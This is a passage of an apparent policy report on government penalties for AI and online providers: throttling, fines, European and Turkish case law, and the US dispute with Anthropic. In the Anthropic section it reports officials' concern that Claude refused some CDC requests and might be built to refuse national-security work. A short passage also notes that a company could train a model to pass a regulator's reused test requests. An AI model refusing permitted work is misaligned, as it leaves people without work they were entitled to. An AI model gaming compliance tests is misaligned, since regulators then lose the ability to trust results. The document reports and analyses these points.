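A strict rule also takes away a government's room to bargain. Under such a rule, Turkey couldn't have spared Facebook the advertising ban for merely starting to comply. The European governments kept some room in 2025 because they chose when to trigger snapback and could use the following 30 days to negotiate.

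Too much discretion also causes problems, as Twitter found when Russia could keep lengthening the list of posts to delete. A rule could fix the list on the first day and ease the penalty in proportion to compliance, so that a company that had dealt with 80% of the items would face 20% of the original slowdown. But the company might then never deal with the hardest 20%.

### Which AI duties can anyone check?

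Automatic reversal needs a condition that someone can observe. Many duties that a government might impose on an AI provider have no such condition.

| Duty | Evidence of compliance | Suitable for automatic reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a local representative | Official register | Yes |
| Publish a privacy notice and an opt-out form | Anyone can look | Yes, but not for whether the company honours the opt-outs |
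| Limit a model to approved customers | Access records | Yes, if a verifier can see them |
| Block one known jailbreak | Repeated trials | Yes, with an agreed pass rate |
| Stop producing sexualised images of real people | Sample requests | Partly |
| Report every serious incident | Reports received | No, because nobody can count the unreported ones |
| Keep human oversight effective | Staffing and training records | No |
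| Make the model safe, or obey national law | No agreed test | No |

The government has to choose a number for the duties in the middle of the table. The unpublished terms that ended the American order against Anthropic's models could have included one, as a pass rate for the new classifier.

A regulator needs many tests to establish that a failure rate is low. If it sends an image generator 3,000 random requests and none produces a forbidden picture, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate for such requests is below one in 1,000. The result doesn't cover users who search for a way around the filter. The regulator also needs new requests each time, or the company can train its model to pass the old ones.

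Human oversight is harder still to verify. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who supervise a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits and overrule it. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) argues that a regulator can see only the procedure, such as whether a company assigned someone and trained them. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but there is experimental evidence for concern. When 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help came from trusting the AI too much. If a government lifted a penalty once a hospital's AI supplier produced training certificates, the hospital's staff might still trust the AI too much.

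For duties like this, a person has to judge whether the company has done enough, so an automatic rule can govern only the timing. The law could give a named official 14 days to rule on a company's claim that it has complied, and end the penalty if the official misses the deadline. That would protect the company from an official who doesn't answer. But it would be reckless if the government had restricted an AI model because it was dangerous, since the model could come back online just because the official had a backlog.

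## When is slowing a service lawful and proportionate?

Even a government whose threat and promise are both believable may have to defend the penalty in court. In most of Europe, judges would apply the proportionality test. The leading European rulings concern blocks and fines, not slowdowns, but they show fairly clearly what a government would have to prove.

### The test applied to a chatbot

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information. A state may restrict it only if the restriction is "prescribed by law", pursues one of a list of aims, and is "necessary in a democratic society". Lawyers often split the last requirement into three, which gives five steps:

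1. A published law has to authorise the measure and limit officials' discretion, so that people can foresee how it might affect them.
2. The measure has to pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety or the rights of others.
3. It has to be suitable, meaning that it can advance that aim.
4. It has to be necessary, so a milder measure that would work as well rules it out.
5. It has to strike a fair balance between the harm it does and the good it achieves.

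Suppose a chatbot has ten million users in a country, and its image tool will edit photographs of people to make them look naked. Only 300,000 of those users ever make images. The provider has ignored an order to fix the tool, and the regulator is considering fining the provider, slowing the whole service, or blocking it.

| Step | Fine | Slowdown | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Common | Very rare | Exists in some countries, usually as a last resort |
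| Legitimate aim | Protecting the people in the photographs | Same | Same |
| Suitability | Only if the provider would rather fix the tool than pay | Only if it hurts the provider enough | Stops the tool for anyone without a VPN |
| Necessity | Usually the mildest option | Only if a fine has failed or clearly would | Only if milder measures have failed or the danger is urgent |
| Balance | Users lose nothing directly | All ten million lose some quality | All ten million lose the service |

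The fine is the easiest to defend. The block protects the people in the photographs, but it cuts off 9.7 million users who never make images.

The slowdown is hardest to justify at the third step, because a slower chatbot still produces the images. A bandwidth limit like Russia's in 2021 would at least mainly affect the image tool, but somebody who wants to humiliate a classmate can wait two minutes for a picture. The regulator would have to justify the slowdown as pressure on the provider and give the court some reason to expect the provider to comply.

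At the fourth step, a court would also ask about narrower measures. If the image tool has its own web address, internet providers could block that address and leave the rest of the chatbot available. App stores could refuse any version of the app that includes the tool. A regulator that slowed the whole service without considering such options would repeat a mistake Turkey made in 2009.

### Google Sites and YouTube in Turkey

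In June 2009 a criminal court in Denizli, Turkey, ordered a block on one website because its owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The site used Google Sites, a free service for making web pages. The telecoms authority told the court that it could block the site only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court agreed to the wider block the next day. Ahmet Yıldırım, who published his academic work on Google Sites, could no longer open his own pages.

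In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that blocking all of Google Sites to reach one website violated Article 10. Turkish law let judges block a particular publication but didn't authorise them to block an entire domain. The Denizli judges had also accepted the telecommunications authority's claim that nothing else would work, without checking whether "a less far-reaching measure" was available, and nobody had weighed the harm to other users. Because the block didn't meet the requirement to be prescribed by law, the European Court didn't examine whether it pursued a legitimate aim or was necessary.

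Under the ruling, a government also probably couldn't avoid Article 10 by arguing that a throttled service is still accessible. Turkey's measure wasn't a complete ban on using the internet, but the court held that its limited effects didn't make it less significant.

An Ankara court similarly blocked all of YouTube in May 2008 over ten videos, and the block lasted until the end of October 2010. Three Turkish legal academics complained, and in *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015) the European Court of Human Rights again found that no law allowed a block on an entire site. The court accepted that all three were victims because they used YouTube actively in their work and had no equivalent. It had earlier rejected a complaint by one of them about two music sites, because he was only an ordinary user who could find music elsewhere.

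Turkish law provided for automatic reversal in both cases. A block was supposed to lapse if prosecutors dropped the criminal case, and officials had to lift it once the illegal content was gone. Yet Yıldırım told the court in April 2012 that he still couldn't open his site, although as far as he knew the case against the other site's owner had ended about 13 months earlier. The Ankara court accepted that people in Turkey could no longer watch the YouTube videos, but it kept the block because people in other countries still could. Automatic reversal in a statute does little to protect a company if nobody carries it out or if a judge can change the condition.

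A legislature can supply a missing legal basis by passing a law. In March 2015 Turkey gave officials explicit power to block a whole site when they couldn't block only the offending part. Turkish statutes also set the percentages for graduated bandwidth cuts and require a judge's approval, so opponents would probably have to challenge the cuts at the later steps of the test.

### A shared address in Russia

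Vladimir Kharitonov ran a website about electronic publishing. In December 2012, Russian internet providers blocked it because it shared an IP address with a collection of cannabis-themed folk tales that Russia's drug control service had judged illegal. An American hosting company kept both sites, and many others, on the same server. The block lasted about three months.

In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that the Russian law used to block Kharitonov's website lacked necessary safeguards. Russian judges had rejected his complaint because the regulator had followed that law. The law didn't require the regulator to check which other sites shared the blocked IP address, although a common lookup tool would have listed them. No court or other independent body had approved the block, nobody had warned the owners of the other sites, and Kharitonov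 had no effective way to challenge it. The European Information Society Institute, a Slovak non-profit, told the court that 97% of the 6.5 million internet resources blocked in Russia by June 2017 had been blocked only because of measures aimed at others.

A regulator that slowed an AI provider's traffic would have to make the same kind of check. Russia's accidental slowing of Microsoft.com and Reddit.com in 2021 would clearly have failed it. With AI, the harm may be harder to spot, because a list of web addresses doesn't show that a hospital's appointment system depends on a chatbot company's model. The provider knows who its customers are but has a motive to overstate how many are hospitals.

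On the same day, the court held in *Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020) that Russia had also violated Article 10 by keeping a whole website blocked even after its owner had removed the one prohibited item. Governments bound by the Convention therefore probably have a legal duty to end a penalty once the company complies.

### Russia's doubling penalty on Google

Russia's penalties on Google show how large a fine can grow when it escalates automatically without a cap. In July 2020 Google suspended the YouTube and Gmail accounts of Tsargrad, a television channel whose owner was under American and European sanctions. In April 2021 a Moscow court ordered Google to restore the accounts or pay a fine of 100,000 roubles (about €1,000) a day, which would double every week with no upper limit.

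| Week of refusal | Penalty per day (roubles) | Total by the end of the week (roubles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 700,000 |
| 10 | 51 million | 716 million |
| 20 | 52 billion | 734 billion |
| 30 | 54 trillion | 752 trillion |

After about eight months, the total would exceed the world's annual economic output. An appeal court capped it at 1 billion roubles (about €11 million), but only until September 2022.

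Google restored the accounts the day after it learned of the appeal ruling, but without the features that let Tsargrad earn money from advertising. The original order had required only access. In March 2022 a bailiff seized about 4.6 billion roubles from Google's Russian company and appointed an expert, without telling Google. Within a day, the expert concluded that an account without advertising income did not count as restored. The bailiff then paid Tsargrad 1 billion roubles, which the channel said it would use to support the invasion of Ukraine.

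Other channels, mostly owned by or linked to the state, brought more than 20 similar claims, and nearly all won. Google calculated that the penalties had exceeded $16 trillion by September 2022. Its Russian subsidiary had filed for bankruptcy that June.

In *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that the penalties were "manifestly disproportionate" because they bore no relation to Tsargrad's loss. According to Google, the channel had been earning 24,400 roubles a day from advertising, so the first day's penalty was four times that amount. The court also found that Russia had acted in bad faith by continuing to collect money after Google had restored access and by stretching the meaning of the order to justify doing so. The judgment became final in October 2025, too late to help Google's Russian company. Russia had left the Convention in September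 2022 and took no part in the proceedings.

The ruling doesn't forbid every automatic increase. A penalty ladder with a maximum, such as Turkey's 90% bandwidth cut, avoids endless doubling. But a 90% cut with no time limit also does more harm every day it continues, so a court would probably want it reviewed regularly.

The case also covered two fines for refusing to remove YouTube videos, including some supporting the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and reports on the war. A Russian court set the first fine at 5% of the combined revenue of several Google companies, or 7.2 billion roubles (€87 million). The second was set at 10%, or 21 billion roubles. The European judges doubted that these fines had any legitimate aim. The Russian courts had never asked whether the videos were false or had harmed anyone.

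The European Court of Human Rights has also ruled against smaller fines. In *Gritsevich and Others v. Russia* (2026), it applied the Google ruling to fines totalling 27.9 million roubles on Twitter and 70 million on Meta over posts about the Navalny protests. These fines were far smaller than Google's, so their purpose probably mattered at least as much as their size.

In *Google LLC and others*, the European judges held that Google has its own right to decide what to host. Muraca (2026), in *Recommender systems, platform power and the case Google LLC and others*, worries that this reasoning could make it harder for liberal democracies to protect free expression from powerful platforms. An AI provider might claim a similar right over what its model produces. But the judges gave special weight to political speech, and a tool that undresses people in photographs would get much less protection.

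### Should users pay for the provider's breach?

The main objection to throttling is that it punishes the wrong people. İFÖD's *Bandwidth Throttling Practices* calls the logic of Turkey's bandwidth cuts "collective punishment" because it penalizes millions of uninvolved users for a company's failure to obey. In the chatbot example, a student with an essay due the next day would bear part of the penalty for an image tool they have never opened.

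Ukraine had to answer a version of this objection after it blocked several Russian services in May 2017, including the social networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki and the email service Mail.ru. Its government told the European judges that it wanted to put financial and other pressure on the companies, not to punish users. The pressure achieved little, since the two networks kept ignoring Ukraine's requests to remove content. The block did more to limit use of the services. By Ukraine's count, VKontakte's audience there fell from 15.9 million to 5 million.

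In *Boyarov and Others v. Ukraine* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights rejected four users' complaints by a majority, without a full ruling. Two users hadn't shown that they used the services for public expression, and a third hadn't finished his appeals in Ukraine. The fourth, a lawyer, had kept using the sites through a VPN and could move to similar services. The judges also took account of the war. They didn't decide whether pressuring a company can justify burdening its users in peacetime.

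The decision suggests that users of a chatbot with several close rivals would find it harder to complain than YouTube users did. A business that had built its product on one provider's model might have a better case, because it could show how the slowdown had harmed it.

A slowdown harms users less per day than a block, but it can harm them more in total if it lasts long enough. A slowdown that removes a share *d* of the service's value to users for *T* days does as much harm as a block lasting *d* × *T* days. If a block would make the provider comply in ten days, a slowdown that removes 30% of the value does less harm only if it works within 33 days, and one that removes 80% only if it works within 12. A milder penalty gives the provider less reason to comply quickly, so either measure could easily do more harm in total.

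Losses also vary widely around the average. A three-second delay before each reply might take away 10% of the value for somebody asking for a recipe, and all of it for somebody using the chatbot as a live interpreter at a doctor's appointment.

A slowdown gives users time to leave, an advantage the formula leaves out. The lawyer in the Ukrainian case complained that he lost access without a transition period to save his files. A throttled chatbot would still let people export their conversations, though slowly, before moving to another service.

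But the reply fails if the slowdown is severe, because it can then amount to a block. İFÖD describes pages that load as empty frames and videos that freeze, and notes that users tend to blame their phone, their internet provider or the platform. When Yıldırım tried to open his blocked site in 2009, he saw a notice naming the court and the date of its order, and he applied to that court a week after the order. Under a secret slowdown, he would have seen a page that never finished loading, and he might have blamed his own equipment instead of going to court.

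A severe, unannounced slowdown can be worse for users than a block. They lose almost as much of the service, and they don't know whose decision to challenge or how long it will last. It would probably also be unlawful, because the lack of notice and remedies counted heavily against Russia in Kharitonov's case.

Public notice is easy to arrange. Internet providers can't insert a message into an encrypted connection without triggering security warnings, but they can text their customers, and the regulator can publish the order. Setting the right severity is harder for a text chatbot, because a bandwidth cut is likely to be either too mild to pass the suitability step or so deep that it amounts to a block. Adding delay or limiting the number of requests would allow more levels of severity between those extremes.

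### European Union law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can begin with a structured dialogue and make the provider's promises binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

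These powers range from mild to severe, but the Act doesn't set a fixed order for them or dates for moving from one to the next. It also doesn't mention slowing a model down. The power to restrict a model could perhaps cover switching off an image tool or limiting it to certain customers. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes that would postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The proposal did not change the August 2026 start date for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

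The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, is closer to a penalty ladder. It gives the Commission these powers over platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU:

- The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.
- It can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.
- If everything else has failed, it can ask the national regulator to seek a court order suspending the service for four weeks, which the court can allow the regulator to extend.

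Unlike Russia's penalty on Google, the daily penalty doesn't compound. A company with a turnover of €10 million a day would owe at most €500,000 a day, or €105 million after 30 weeks.

A service can be suspended only if its breach is causing serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The regulator must first require the company's management to draw up a plan for ending the breach, and must give interested parties at least two weeks to comment before going to court. Editing someone's photograph to undress them is a crime in many countries, but a judge might not see it as a threat to life or safety. The suspension is temporary and technical, but the law doesn't provide for slowing the service as an earlier step.

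The Act applies to some AI through the platforms that contain it. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). By then X had restricted Grok's image tool. The Commission can impose measures if X doesn't change enough, or accept commitments from X if it does, according to Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026).

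The Commission uses these powers slowly. It began investigating X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, the first fine under the Act, for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and limits on researchers' access to data. Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X* (March 2026) reports that X had by then proposed changes to the badges, while the Grok investigation continued. A company that expected another two-year wait would have little reason to fear the later steps.

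A standalone chatbot fits the Digital Services Act less well, because the Act covers services that carry or store users' content or search the web. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, but one that only writes its own answers probably doesn't.

EU rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, are a further obstacle to throttling. A 2015 regulation bars providers from slowing particular services, with a few exceptions. One exception lets them do so to comply with a law, or with an order that a court or authorised public body makes under a law, but only for as long as necessary. An EU government would therefore need a law that met EU standards, and couldn't simply ask its telecoms companies to slow a chatbot, as Vietnam appears to have done with Facebook.

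### Britain's court orders

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the media regulator, Ofcom, fine a service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and add daily penalties. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its questions, plus £100 a day until it answered, for up to 60 days. Unlike Russia's penalty, the daily penalty was capped, at a total of £6,000, but it was perhaps too small to matter.

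If a company still refuses to comply, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop working with it. If that wouldn't prevent significant harm, the court can order internet providers or app stores to restrict access to the service. In urgent cases, the court can make a temporary version of either order more quickly.

The order of these steps partly answers the objection that technical penalties punish users. For the chatbot with the image tool, a court could stop British customers from buying subscriptions while leaving the free version available. The provider would lose revenue before its users lost the service. But this would put little pressure on a provider that earned nothing in Britain, so the next step would be to restrict access.

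Ofcom's investigation of Grok's images concerned the version on X, where users share what they make. The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share content with each other or that search several websites, but it left gaps in its coverage of chatbots that people use alone. The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. None of the British orders is designed to slow a service down.

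### Bills in the United States

American courts use a somewhat looser test than European ones for laws that burden speech without targeting its content. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it barred from the United States. The government had to show an important interest and avoid burdening much more speech than necessary, but it didn't have to choose the least restrictive measure available. An American court might therefore uphold a slowdown that a European court would reject because a slightly milder measure was available.

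Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main control | Power to stop or limit models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Block a dangerous model |
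| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Withhold approval, or block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Block a dangerous model, or limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act's limit on capabilities is the closest of these powers to throttling, but it would slow the development of new models, not the service that customers already use. Most of that proposal would not take effect for 18 months. All three powers are aimed at dangerous frontier models, so they would be poorly suited to dealing with one offensive image tool. The government can act abruptly without any of them, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

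### Does any law provide for throttling an AI provider in steps?

No known law in any country provides for slowing an AI provider's service. Turkey comes closest. It has graduated penalties for social networks and game platforms, and İFÖD describes a 2022 change to its telecoms law that covers internet messaging and calling services such as WhatsApp. The regulator can fine a service up to 30 million lira and, if it doesn't pay or withholds information, cut its bandwidth by 95%. Turkey hasn't used this power because the detailed rules were still only a draft in March 2025.

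Parliament didn't write any of these rules for chatbots, although a bandwidth cut to X would also slow the version of Grok built into it. İFÖD reports that the regulator applied none of the penalties in the internet law or the telecoms law during 2025. When Turkey slowed social media that year, it used a separate emergency power that has no graduated steps and doesn't require the platforms to have broken any rule.

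## How is the power to slow services abused, and can safeguards prevent it?

On 19 March 2025, Turkish police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and a leading rival of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. As protests began, the government slowed nine services across the city, including X, Instagram, WhatsApp and Signal, for about 42 hours. It used its emergency power, not the graduated penalties. The government hadn't asked the companies for anything, so they could do nothing to end the slowdown.

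### Ten years of slowdowns in Turkey

İFÖD lists 18 slowdowns between July 2015 and September 2025. The Turkish government had no legal authority for the first nine. It gave itself the power by decree in August 2016, a month after a failed coup, and parliament later made the decree permanent without changing it. The table covers the nine slowdowns for which İFÖD gives a duration.

| Date | Event | Area | Hours | Legal basis |
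|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Turkish military operation in Syria | National | 40 | None |
| October 2015 | Bombing at Ankara's railway station | National | 12 | None |
| July 2016 | Coup attempt | National | 2 | None |
| February 2020 | Attack in Idlib, Syria | National | 16 | Emergency power |
| November 2022 | Bombing on İstiklal Avenue, Istanbul | National | 8 | Emergency power |
| February 2023 | Earthquakes | National | 10 | Emergency power |
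| October 2024 | Attack on the aerospace company TUSAŞ | National | 16–17 | Emergency power |
| March 2025 | Detention of İmamoğlu | Istanbul | 42 | Emergency power |
| September 2025 | Police cordon around an opposition party's offices | Istanbul | 21 | Emergency power |

Some of these slowdowns had a recognisable purpose. After the TUSAŞ attack, the regulator said images of it would spread fear and panic. But throttling slows calls for help as much as false rumours. In February 2023, two days after the earthquakes, the regulator slowed Twitter while survivors and volunteers were using it to organise rescues. The regulator later said it had been fighting disinformation. İFÖD says the slowdown hampered the rescue work, but doesn't estimate how much.

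İFÖD regards 2025 as the year Turkey began to use throttling against the political opposition, rather than just after attacks and disasters. The change looks less sudden given that İFÖD's own list includes a slowdown in November 2016, when police detained members of parliament from the pro-Kurdish HDP. But the 2025 slowdowns went further than the one in 2024 by including WhatsApp and Signal, which people use mainly for private conversations.

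### Why slowing a service suits abuse

Users who can't load a page tend to blame their phone or the platform, so the government avoids much of the anger that a block would cause. But İFÖD measures connection speeds itself and reported the March 2025 slowdown the same day, and the regulator later confirmed that the orders existed. Because the regulator has kept its reasons secret, people can't properly examine why the government slowed a service, even when they can prove that it did.

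A government could more easily deny slowing an AI service. Chatbots often slow down when many people are using them, and an outside tester can measure the delay but can't tell what caused it. If a government ordered the provider to slow the service, the order might also forbid the provider to tell anyone.

The equipment also makes abuse easy. Russia used its inspection boxes to slow Twitter in 2021, then used the same technology against the anti-censorship network Tor that December, according to Human Rights Watch. In September 2021, shortly before parliamentary elections, some internet providers temporarily blocked Google Docs, which Navalny's team had used to publish a list of the candidates most likely to beat the ruling party. The authorities denied blocking it. Remote controls on AI chips would carry a similar risk, because an authority that can withhold a licence when a safety rule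 is broken can also withhold it for other reasons.

Refusing to install inspection boxes gives only partial protection. A government without them can still slow everything at once, although more people will notice and object. During military operations in south-eastern Turkey in 2015, for example, mobile networks dropped from 3G to the much slower 2G.

Governments outside Turkey and Russia interfere with the internet too. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. The count includes complete cuts as well as severe slowdowns, so it does not measure how common throttling is on its own.

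### Orders that nobody may read

Under Turkey's emergency power, the president's office decides on a slowdown and the regulator passes the order to internet providers, which have two hours to carry it out. Applicants have requested the documents behind the recent slowdowns under Turkey's freedom-of-information law. Courts keep ruling in their favor, but they still have not received the documents.

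The regulator didn't answer a request for documents after the 2022 bombing. After the earthquakes, it refused a request and implied that the documents were classified as "restricted". An Ankara court unanimously overturned that refusal in February 2024 because the regulator hadn't explained why the documents were secret. The regulator lost its appeal that November, 21 months after the slowdown, but still hasn't released the documents.

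For the slowdowns of October 2024 and March 2025, the regulator instead disclosed the dates and reference numbers of the orders but not their contents. In October 2025, an Ankara court overturned both refusals to disclose the contents. The ruling on the 2024 documents became final in May 2026, but the regulator has not released those either. In its reply about the September 2025 slowdown, the regulator cited the rulings against it and accepted that all contained the same criticism, but said it was up to the president's office to justify the secrecy.

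In July 2025 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled unanimously in another case that officials violate freedom of expression when they withhold information after a final judgment. It has not yet ruled on a complaint about the earthquake documents. All this litigation concerns only whether the public may read the orders, and nobody has yet tested whether the reasons in them were good enough.

### Would democratic laws give authoritarian governments cover?

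If a democracy adopted graduated throttling, less democratic governments might cite it to justify their own, as they have done with other internet laws. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 allowed fines of up to €50 million for social networks that mishandled complaints about illegal content. Human Rights Watch noted in 2018 that Russia, Singapore and the Philippines had cited the act as a good example while considering laws of their own. Turkish officials also cited it in 2020 when they defended the law that created the penalty ladder. But Turkey had added an advertising ban and throttling, which the German law did not contain.

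Similar laws in two countries don't prove that one copied the other. In June 2021 Russia's parliament required foreign websites with more than 500,000 daily Russian users to open local offices. Companies that refused risked an advertising ban, payment restrictions, and partial or full blocking. Turkey had passed a similar law about a year earlier, but Human Rights Watch doesn't report that Russia copied it. Two governments trying to control the same American companies could easily have had the same idea independently.

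Others argue that authoritarian governments will throttle services whatever democracies do, and Turkey's record mostly supports them. The government slowed the internet nine times in the year before it had any law allowing this, and nine times in the nine years after it passed one. It therefore needed neither legal authority nor a foreign example. The comparison can't show what effect the law had, though, because Turkey had an unusual number of attacks in 2015 and 2016.

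A foreign example probably matters more in countries where judges and voters still restrain the government. Officials there could tell a court that a respected democracy had accepted throttling as proportionate. This is still conjecture, because no established democracy seems to have penalized disobedient companies by throttling their services.

### The blacklisting of Anthropic

A democracy can also abuse its power over an AI provider. Whether the United States did so in 2026 is still disputed. The government barred federal agencies and military contractors from dealing with Anthropic, though it didn't slow the company's service. Throttling would raise the same question of how a court can tell whether a government is protecting the public or punishing a critic.

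The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

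On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of declaring the company essential to national security and forcing it to supply its models without restrictions.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

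The government says it could no longer trust the company. Officials find AI models hard to inspect, and they feared that Anthropic might build its own moral and policy judgments into a new version without telling them. They pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

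Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The main justification was a four-page memo, written one working day after Hegseth announced the result. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

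The government's technical argument also changed during the case. Michael first said that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. After the company showed that it couldn't access a model once the military installed it, the government instead cited the risk of a sabotaged update. The military and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it, and the government didn't explain in its records why those tests wouldn't be enough.

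The government's argument also undermined Hegseth's ultimatum. Lin read the government's filings as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the penalty just by accepting the contract terms. If so, the chance that compliance would have prevented punishment, *q* in the earlier formula, was close to zero.

Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. In March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, Lin had written that if the government was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the March decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

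The department had also designated Anthropic under a separate law on federal purchasing, and another court has upheld that designation. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the company's challenge on 25 September by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse national-security work. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and worried that an overly restricted model could shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

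On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. Under the two current rulings, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work, but the administration can't enforce the government-wide ban or the order against contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

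Both rulings allow the military to reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but they differ over whether the military was also punishing speech. Anthropic says the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk.

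Lin had unusually clear evidence of motive because officials had expressed their anger in public posts and in the memo. A judge would have much less evidence of motive if a government slowed a provider's service and cited only security. The June order against Fable 5 was closer to that situation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which filed a brief for Anthropic, leaves open whether the export controls were "another attempt to punish Anthropic or simply a misguided security measure".

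### Testing the safeguards

A democracy could use six safeguards to limit its power to throttle AI providers that don't comply. The table compares these safeguards with Turkey's emergency power.

| Safeguard | On paper in Turkey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Court order beforehand | No, a judge reviews the order afterwards | Judges approved the 2024 and 2025 orders within about a day |
| Publication | Only on request, under the freedom-of-information law | The regulator withheld the documents despite final judgments |
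| Time limit | The order lapses without a judge's approval | The slowdowns ended before the deadline for a ruling |
| Independent trigger | No | The president's office decided |
| Compensation for error | Not in the emergency provision | Users had no automatic payment to claim |
| Ban during elections and protests | No | The government slowed services during protests |

Turkey requires notice and prior court approval for its graduated penalties, but these safeguards didn't restrain these slowdowns because the emergency power requires neither. Safeguards on a new penalty achieve little if officials can do the same thing under an older power with fewer limits. A country that allowed throttling would need to make the new procedure the only lawful way to slow a service, or put similar limits on its emergency powers.

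Review after the fact often comes too late to stop a slowdown. The Turkish government has 24 hours to submit an order to a judge, who then has 48 hours to rule. The longest slowdown under this power lasted 42 hours, so a judge could meet the deadline and still reject the order only after the slowdown had ended. In 2022 the government did not seek a judge's approval for a slowdown that lasted eight hours.

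American courts also acted only after harm had begun. Lin's first order came 27 days after Trump's announcement, which is fast for a lawsuit. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a government contract. A court should therefore hear both sides before a penalty begins, unless the danger is too urgent to allow time for a hearing.

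In Turkey, a 24-hour limit would have shortened only one of the six timed slowdowns since the 2016 law. It would also make throttling useless for forcing compliance, because a company could wait a day. A renewable limit puts more pressure on companies, but officials can keep renewing it. In January 2020 India's Supreme Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a case about a shutdown in Kashmir, that the government had to publish its orders and couldn't suspend internet access indefinitely. Officials kept issuing new orders, and mobile internet in most of the region stayed at 2G speed until February 2021.

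A publication requirement would be a stronger safeguard if unpublished orders had no legal force. Internet providers would then have a reason to refuse secret orders, and nobody would need to sue for 21 months to get a copy. Providers that depend on the government for their licences might still obey. A publication requirement also can't make up for a regulator that ignores the courts. The Turkish regulator ignored final judgments, whereas the American government followed Lin's first order for more than five months while it fought the case.

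An independent trigger looks more useful. A government could slow a service only after a body outside its control found that the company had broken a specific rule. None of the 18 Turkish slowdowns would have met this condition, because İFÖD's list links each one to an attack, a disaster or a political event, not to a company's breach.

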